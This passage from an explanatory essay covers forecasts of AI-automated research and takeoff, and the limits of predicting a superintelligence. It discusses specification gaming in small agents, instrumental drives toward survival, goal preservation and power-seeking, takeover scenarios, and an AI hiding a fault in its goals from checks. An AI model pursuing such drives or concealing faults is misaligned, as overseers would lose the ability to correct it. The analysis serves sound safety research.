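That August report shows how slowly information gets out. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

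The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI research automation is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.3 to 3, and there is no agreement on how much of it comes from AI, so it is hard to tell when the company crosses the threshold.

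METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and gave a separate assessment of the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The assessment came almost four months after the date it covered. At twice the old pace, that delay covers as much progress as between seven and eight months did before, and it would cover more if research sped up further. Until the review came out, governments and the public had to rely on the August statement.

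As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations.

Regular figures on computing power would help settle the dispute over experiment compute if someone independent could check them. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. The share of research that AI performs is also hard to interpret, because DeepMind had AI writing most of its production code and still reported no significant speed-up.

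## What forecasting models give once research is automated

Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive requires a number for every unknown discussed so far, including those nobody has measured. The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, covers the path from today's coding agents to superintelligence in one calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it is the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't trust its dates very much, and he trusts its results on takeoff even less.

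### How the model works

The forecasters first estimate when an automated coder will arrive. They extend the trend in METR's time horizon and guess how long a horizon an AI would need to replace all the software engineers at a leading company. Their estimate is the date when the extended trend reaches that horizon.

The forecasters adjust the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, which slows it, and for AI's help with research, which speeds it up. They also let each doubling of the horizon come faster than the last, because they expect some AI to eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length. That AI's horizon would be infinite, which a plain exponential never reaches. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the automated coder arrived in 2029 on the accelerating trend and in 2034 on a plain exponential. The plain exponential gave 2030 if he assumed that the horizon doubled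 about every four months, as it has for recent models.

The forecast also depends on how long a task the AI must be able to do. Kokotajlo wondered whether succeeding at 80% of tasks that take a person a month would be enough, or whether the tasks would have to take a person a hundred years. The second horizon is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes nearly three and a half years.

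Once AI does all the coding, a company can set up experiments faster, but it has no extra chips to run them on. Progress then depends on research taste, the ability to pick good experiments, so the model's next stage focuses on that. In their August 2026 settings, the forecasters assumed the top researcher at a company gets about four times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. They also assumed AI's taste improves by 2.3 (Lifland), 2.7 (Brendan Halstead) or 3 (Kokotajlo) standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

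In the earlier example, a superintelligent AI researcher was 9.3 standard deviations above the median researcher. If progress continues at the 2025 pace, an AI that starts level with the median needs about three years to cover that distance using Kokotajlo's rate, and about four using Lifland's. If research is ten times as fast by then, those times fall to roughly four and five months.

The last stage starts when AI does all the research. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the last, even with no new chips and no further gains in coding. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, they also let the company's computing power keep growing during takeoff.

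### Which inputs anyone has measured

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Most of the guesses are in the later stages.

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its growth | METR's measurements |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | Projections |
| Horizon an automated coder would need | Judgement |
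| How fast AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures, adjusted in 2026 after an early evaluation of taste itself |
| How skill at AI research translates into general ability | A conversion the forecasters call "very rough" |

The time horizon itself may be a poor measure of how AI performs in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, a forecaster could correct for it by requiring a longer horizon. That factor is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI would reach a given real-world horizon about 20 months later. But Naam also finds that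 the gap is growing, which would mean that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than the trend the model extrapolates.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The forecasters run the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random. The middle column below shows the results of the December version with Lifland's inputs. Lifland then adjusted these results by judgement.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Share of runs | Lifland's own forecast |
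|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| Over three years | 57% | 40% |

An interval that leaves out the fastest and slowest tenth of the runs must run from under a year to well over three years. Lifland's adjustment also moves the median from over three years to between one and three. He made it mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or automates the wider economy, and because a company with huge amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These are good reasons, but they come from outside the model, and they change whether the forecast is that takeoff will probably take more or less than three years.

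In 38% of the runs, better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last. In the rest, the loop never accelerates by itself, but growing computing power can still bring AI to superintelligence, though it usually takes longer. With median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8. The earlier model behind *AI 2027* used values of *r* between about 1.6 and 2.8, so each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the earlier worked example, a difference of roughly this size meant that ten doublings took six years instead of ten months. In 17% of the new model's runs, the loop is at least as strong as it was in the old model.

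Short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to go together in the model. Among runs that automate coding by 2027, 35% have a loop at least roughly as aggressive as the old model's, about twice the overall share. This is partly because the forecasters specified that coding and taste improve at related rates. Kokotajlo is not sure they should have. He suspects that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then. The forecasters now expect automation in 2027, so the assumed link between coding and taste affects how fast a takeoff they should expect.

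### Four revisions in a year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the arrival of superintelligence in a story with dates. They considered their forecast much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then they could mostly extend trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI in the scenario speeds up AI research, which they thought was inherently harder to predict. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

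The forecasters have changed their dates four times since then.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

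A superhuman coder is somewhat harder to build than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is harder still. So the table understates both the delay in December 2025 and the move to earlier dates in November 2026.

In December 2025, the model's dates moved further than the forecasters' did. With median inputs, the old model had given January 2027 or September 2028 for the superhuman coder, depending on the shape of the time horizon trend, while the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger of the two differences, about five years.

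| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Chips for experiments counted as an input to research | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Most of this came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence. The old model had not properly allowed for research getting harder, and a bug made it overestimate how much AI would help before AI could do all the coding. Lifland's own median had been 2030 when the model's was 2028, because he assumed the model contained mistakes he hadn't found, as the December corrections confirmed.

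*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier, this time mainly because of new evidence. New models had kept up the faster trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. However, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time, that judgement alone makes the date about six months earlier.

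By August 2026, the forecasters wanted a better measure than time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the revenue of the leading AI company and the speed-up that AI gives its software engineers. For a simple version of the speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

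Nobody knows the present speed-up very well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR trial, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, a speed-up of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. The method is less sensitive to its starting point than one might expect, because a 75-fold error in the speed-up's excess over 1 is only about six doublings.

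All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement was weak evidence, because the methods share most of one model and the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admitted that they might have been biased towards confirming what they already believed. Three months later, they found that the model had missed something important about the present.

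### The four per cent surprise

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making overall AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

One such miss doesn't refute a model, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 25 events a 4% chance each should expect about one to happen. But this prediction looked only three months ahead, and much of the acceleration had already happened when the forecasters made it. They were wrong mainly about the present, and an error in the starting point grows when the process being forecast compounds. The miss also concerned one of the most important quantities in the model, not a minor one picked afterwards because the forecast had failed.

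The forecasters looked for the cause in the model's parameter values and structure, including how it treats coding AI that is almost able to replace all the engineers. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

The December correction may well have contributed to the model's error. Its largest part was a two-year delay from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, and METR's report suggests the model underestimated that help. The correction fixed real mistakes in the old model but may have moved its output away from the truth. The forecasters estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is now about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

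Most other measures are behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 to 84%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 came true on time. Its 2026 predictions about China were less accurate, as the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects.

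The inferred 1.7 could also be wrong. If AI caused only 44% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli's argument about chips implies, its contribution would be about 1.4, which is closer to the model's forecast.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of notes begun that year, argues for a different explanation, in which Anthropic's models sped up because the company began large-scale reinforcement learning, later than OpenAI did. In its account, AI's help with Anthropic's research had little to do with the speedup. The evidence is public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's made a similar jump only in late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, but the industry has not doubled its pace twice.

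Reinforcement learning is a serious alternative explanation, because nobody credited OpenAI's jump in 2024 to coding agents, which weren't good enough then. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's researchers report so much more help from AI than before, though they might report that anyway. If reinforcement learning caused the jump, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in roughly a straight line at the new pace, whereas they should keep accelerating if AI is doing more and more of the research. METR's estimate rose when it added Anthropic's newest unreleased model, which slightly favours the second explanation, but one model is weak evidence.

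### The replacement forecasts

After the model failed, Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler methods and a filtered version of the model.

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each extra index point adds to AI's help with research | July or December 2027 |
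| Trend in the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the help that researchers report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are within about a year and a half of each other, which is close for forecasts of this kind. But the six rows are far from independent. The straight-line extrapolation of taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and several of the other methods use figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR misjudged the cause of its acceleration, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction.

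There is particular reason to doubt the February date, because the forecasters got it by discarding at least 24 of every 25 runs and keeping only those that matched one estimate. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company by September 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) offers some support for this, citing preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR found that AI still contributed mostly by helping people, so the filtered runs may reproduce the speed-up by giving AI more research taste than it has. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

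Most of these methods forecast only as far as the superhuman AI researcher. Only the filtered model and Davidson's simple model also describe how research speeds up afterwards. The 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 therefore depends heavily on a model whose predictions had just proved badly wrong.

A variant of the model, described in a post by ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much depends on that stretch. It divides research taste into two parts. One is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up at larger scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The other is knowing whether a better score means the AI is better at anything people care about. That is harder to check, so AI may learn it more slowly.

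If both kinds of taste improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the variant gives top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If the second kind improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date becomes February 2029. The 0.5 is as much a guess as the 3, but it is reasonable to distinguish the two kinds of taste, and doing so delays the forecast date by 20 months. That is more than the spread among the dates that the replacement methods give for the earlier milestone.

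### Good updating or a model that fits any answer

In 2025, Lifland moved his date for automated coding two years later. By April 2026 he had moved it about two years earlier, and by November he expected a harder milestone in 2027. A sceptic could conclude from these revisions that the model gives whatever answer its authors currently find plausible.

Forecasters are supposed to change their minds, and these forecasters said in advance what would change theirs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect earlier dates if benchmark trends continued at the same pace, if AI revenue grew fourfold in 2026, or if better data on how much AI helps engineers pointed that way. He thought progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. The trends held up instead, and he moved his dates earlier.

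The size of the revisions is also less alarming given how uncertain the forecasters said they were. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles in December were nearly sixty years apart, so a two-year shift in his median is unsurprising if he meant that range seriously. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the people who updated in November for not doing so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he thinks people should not have needed METR to confirm it.

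A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next month should move now. Kokotajlo broke this rule once, in December, when he had private information that pointed to earlier dates and said he expected his next update to go that way, but left his median unchanged. The three moves towards earlier dates in 2026 are weaker evidence of a bias. If the direction of each revision were a coin toss, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

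The case against the model is stronger when we look at how much it leaves to its users. In August, the three forecasters used the same model and had access to the same public evidence, and produced these dates for the automated coder after their own adjustments:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
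| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. The model makes an arrival before 2027 look unlikely but does little to rule out a late one.

Outside critics had also doubted the earlier version. One complained that its forecast barely depended on the length of task AI could currently do. The forecasters replied that the medians in the critic's own graph varied substantially, from 2027 to 2035. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group accepted that some points from another critic had been useful in building the new model. Publishing a model made it possible to find these errors, which is an advantage over relying on an intuition that nobody can inspect.

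So far, the record supports the favourable reading for the date of automation. METR's trends and company data constrain that forecast to some degree, and the forecasters could discover within three months that they were wrong. They have had no such check on takeoff. In August, without any new observations of takeoff, they realised the model had ignored the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. Correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

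Halstead tried to allow for other missing steps. In a random quarter of the runs, he set a six-month minimum on the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. To allow for AI that builds chips, he also set a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit in each run, with equal chances for each of the four options. These round numbers are a sensible way to handle steps that nobody has thought of. But they strongly affect the fastest and slowest takeoffs in his forecast, and he could not have determined from the available data whether the minimum should be two, six or twelve months.

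## Predicting a system smarter than the forecaster

With a perfect model of takeoff, we could predict when superintelligence would arrive, but not what it would do afterwards. Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment.

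Vinge (1993) generalized from this experience in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calling the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future" that kept moving closer to the present. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

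Part of Vinge's argument is about speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action without carrying it out. He argued that a mind that did this much faster than people do would make the future as different from human history as people are from animals.

Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is also better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Forecasters can say a fair amount about weak superhumanity, since a million very fast engineers would presumably do what engineers do now, only sooner. Vinge thought considering strong superhumanity would give better guesses, but admitted he had only analogies for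 what would follow.

### Moves and outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of superintelligence, made the argument more precise with a chess example. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game more confidently than the next move.

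In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore changes only his forecast of who wins.

Arbital extends this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If you give blunders a total probability of 2% on each move because you can't rule them out, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of making at least one blunder over 40 moves (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

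If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your chances of winning are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

This is a problem for anyone who writes a detailed scenario of life with a superintelligence. A writer who chooses its actions one plausible step at a time describes something like RandomBlue, a system that does what a person might think of doing. The writer can greatly underestimate the superintelligence even if each step looks reasonable.

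### What a known goal tells a forecaster

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. To make that prediction, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

To predict that a superintelligence will probably achieve a goal, forecasters need to know that it has the goal, that it is capable enough, and that the goal is achievable. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would not be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it could, for example, cure ageing. Knowing that an extremely capable system aims to cure ageing would justify predicting a serious attempt, but the attempt would have a good chance of success only if a cure is possible.

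The prediction also depends on how strong the opposition is. In the Elo system, which rates chess players, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With an 800-point advantage, the expected score is 99%. With a 400-point advantage it is 91%, and between equals it is 50%, however good both players are. If two rival companies or governments had equally capable superintelligences with opposed goals, an observer who knew both goals perfectly would still have no idea which side would win.

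Even a correct forecast of the outcome may leave out most of what people care about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. A forecaster who predicted a cure would have been right but would have missed the harm done in finding it. How a chess player wins hardly matters to anyone except the players, but how a superintelligence reaches its goal can affect everyone.

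Chess programs are also easy to predict away from the board. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine every move a strong program might play, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence would be better than people at almost everything, so few areas would remain where people could predict its limits this way. They would still know that it could not play noughts and crosses better than a person who already knows the best moves, or send a signal faster than light.

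The chess argument supports much weaker predictions if the forecaster does not know the system's goal. Arbital suggests that people who found a well-designed alien machine might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. They could infer that its builders were intelligent and needed energy, but not what the builders would do next or whether it would be good for humans.

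### The 1998 symposium

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity concept, to find out how literally Vinge meant that the future after the singularity was unknowable. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that 13 of them commented, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people had conflated separate claims. Progress might become extremely fast, and superintelligence might arrive, without the future becoming unpredictable. He called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that people cannot know anything about the period, not just that they know little now. Anyone who fully believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not predict the effects of their actions.

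Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent systems competed, forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. And because people would build the first superintelligence, he expected it to have its makers' values, probably, unless they made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and work out what kind of world each would lead to.

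The prediction of expansion into space may well hold over a million years, but it is little help in forecasting the first decade. The prediction about values matters more, and it depends on people being able to give an AI the values they intend. Bostrom also conceded that even someone who knew the values might find it hard to compute which arrangement of matter best satisfies them.

Vinge suggested that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as a goldfish understands people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and theories of minds, logic and computation. Large groups already understand and run systems too complex for any one member. He thought our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

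Hal Finney, a computer scientist on the mailing list, thought that even insects do better than the comparison implies. A butterfly avoids large animals, and this crude model of humans is useful because some people try to catch butterflies. People might likewise predict the few aspects of superhuman behaviour that they most need to. But the butterfly's instinct evolved over a very long time among large animals, and the butterfly can't use it to predict that someone will build a car park on the meadow. The first people to live with a superintelligence would have no such history with one.

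In his replies, Vinge retreated to the weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson and had come to find the moderate view more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by the rest of the mind. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to how fast change would come.

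Hanson won the argument about whether people could understand superhuman minds at all, but this helps forecasters less than it seems to, because understanding something after an explanation is much easier than predicting it. A student can follow a proof that she could never have found. Similarly, people might understand a superintelligence's inventions quite well once it had explained them, even if they had failed to predict any of them.

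### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three ways people might predict a superintelligence's behaviour. He needed them because he also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, a forecaster cannot assume that a very intelligent system will have the same goals as wise people.

Forecasters can base some predictions on a system's design. If the builders can give a system a goal that it keeps, a forecaster can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more capable systems should pursue it more effectively. The chess argument then applies, because the forecaster knows the system's goal.

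Current training methods do not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended. Thorstad collects examples from small systems. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned in training to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such errors would grow into catastrophic ones, because modern language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood the problem, but it is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do if it had the chance.

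Inheritance from humans is another basis for predicting a system's motives. A digital mind made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, though Bostrom warned that the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Language models, which he did not have in mind, are a partial case of inheritance. They pick up a great deal of human moral understanding from human writing, but a system can have that understanding without sharing the values.

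The last ground for prediction does not depend on knowing the system's final goal. Bostrom argued that survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and more resources are intermediate goals that help with almost any final one. A system whose goal is to compute digits of π and one whose goal is to make paperclips both need electricity, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It helps forecasters only a little. An article from the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, says that it makes superintelligent behaviour "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint".

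### What follows if the goals are random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested how much a forecaster can predict from instrumental convergence alone. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence called Sia and represents her desires with a number *D*(*W*) for each complete way *W* that the world might turn out. Sia chooses the act *A* with the highest expected value,

Σ *P*ₐ(*W*) × *D*(*W*),

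where *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of *W* if she does *A*. To represent total ignorance about her goals, Gallow draws the numbers at random. Every outcome is worth the same on average, high values are as likely as low ones, and the value of one outcome says nothing about the value of another.

With only two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With more than two, she has some mild tendencies. She leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected value of an act has a standard deviation of

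σ × √(Σ *P*ₐ(*W*)²).

This equals σ for an act with one certain outcome and half of σ for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An average of four random numbers tends to fall near the middle, so an act with four outcomes is less likely to be the best option. The effect is modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also tends to keep her options open. Suppose she is offered a different one of ten prizes each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she cares only about which prize she gets, the first has a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits nine times out of ten.

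Finally, she often prefers to keep her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and choose between *a* and *b* later, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

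| Intermediate goal on Bostrom's list | What Gallow finds with random desires |
|---|---|
| Keeping present goals | More likely than not in many decisions |
| Survival | No general tendency |
| Better thinking | No general tendency, and perhaps one against it, because the results are hard to foresee |
| Better technology | The same |
| More resources | No general tendency |

Sia may risk death even though a dead agent has no options. If every round of Russian roulette she survives brings her a new choice, and a safe option ends the game, she will probably play, because playing opens up more possible plans and a random set of desires is more likely to favour one of them. Gallow also proves that in a realistic decision with four acts, Sia has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing any given one, so a forecaster who knows nothing about her desires cannot confidently rule out any of them.

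Bostrom's defenders can reasonably reply that real goals are not random in this way. Someone who wants paperclips prefers a world with a million of them to a world with 999,999, and prefers both to a world with none. In Gallow's model, Sia's opinion of one of these worlds is independent of her opinion of the others. Companies also train AI to complete tasks, and many tasks go better with more time, money and computing power. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's case starts from ignorance about the system's goals. The result shows that predicting that a trained AI will care about resources requires some evidence about the AI's goals and situation. It does not show that the AI would be indifferent to resources.

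An agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he will not try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad adds that he would not rob a bank even though money is useful to him, because he also cares about other people and the law. He separates three claims: that power would help most agents, that most agents would seek some of it, and that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and he thinks the usual arguments do not establish the last.

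Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to Bostrom. It considers several definitions of power and finds that power is a convergent goal under each, though to different degrees. But the results are more likely to predict how AI systems behave if those systems have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Instrumental convergence may therefore be of little use for predicting a system that has to bargain with people and other AIs, and more useful for one that could take over. A forecaster would first need to know which situation the system will be in, and that depends on how fast takeoff goes and how many companies are close to the lead.

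### Goals after many generations

Bostrom's argument for predictability through design assumes that the system keeps the goal its designers gave it. With recursive self-improvement, people choose at most the first system's goals, and later systems choose or train the goals of their successors.

The usual argument for goal stability is that an agent that changed its goal would be less likely to achieve its current one. Gallow's two-in-three result gives this some support, though he also describes exceptions. In one, Sia wants to press the left button as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want to press the right button, so achieving her present goal means changing it.

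In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can drop a goal without failing to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time the means are missing, the goal is gone too. This seems right if rationality only forbids mismatches between an agent's current goals and current actions. But an agent that plans ahead can see that dropping its present goal would make that goal less likely to be achieved, and that may be enough to stop it. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of agent AI training produces.

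A system that tries to preserve its goals may still fail. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the chess argument to agents that build successors or modify their own code. If the successor is more capable, its builder cannot predict exactly what it will do and has to rely on more abstract reasons for trusting it. So every generation of AI faces a version of the problem that people face with the first. But an AI could study its successor with better tools than people have.

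Clark's example of compounding errors extends to other error rates. If each generation passes on its goals with fidelity *a*, and nobody corrects the errors, the fidelity after *n* generations is *aⁿ*.

| Fidelity per generation | After 50 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

The simplest reading is that each handover carries a 0.1% risk of a fault, so 61% is the chance that no fault has occurred after 500 handovers. This assumes that the risk is the same each time and independent of what happened before, and that every fault is permanent.

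Clark asks for a method that is completely accurate and has a theoretical basis for staying accurate as systems get smarter. Correction between generations would make that demand less severe. Suppose that in each generation a working system still has a 0.1% chance *e* of acquiring a fault, but a check also has a chance *c* of finding and repairing a fault that is already there. If *p* is the probability that the goals are intact, then

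next *p* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

In the long run, *p* settles at *c*/(*c* + *e*) instead of falling towards zero.

| Chance of repairing an existing fault, per generation | Intact after 50 generations | Intact after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 96% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% |

Even a check that catches only 1 fault in 100 each time removes most of the long-run decline, because it is repeated many times, but it has to keep working on faulty systems. If a fault in an AI's goals also leads the AI to hide that fault, or makes it worse at inspecting its successor, the repair rate could drop to nearly zero when repairs are needed, and the first row of the table would apply again.

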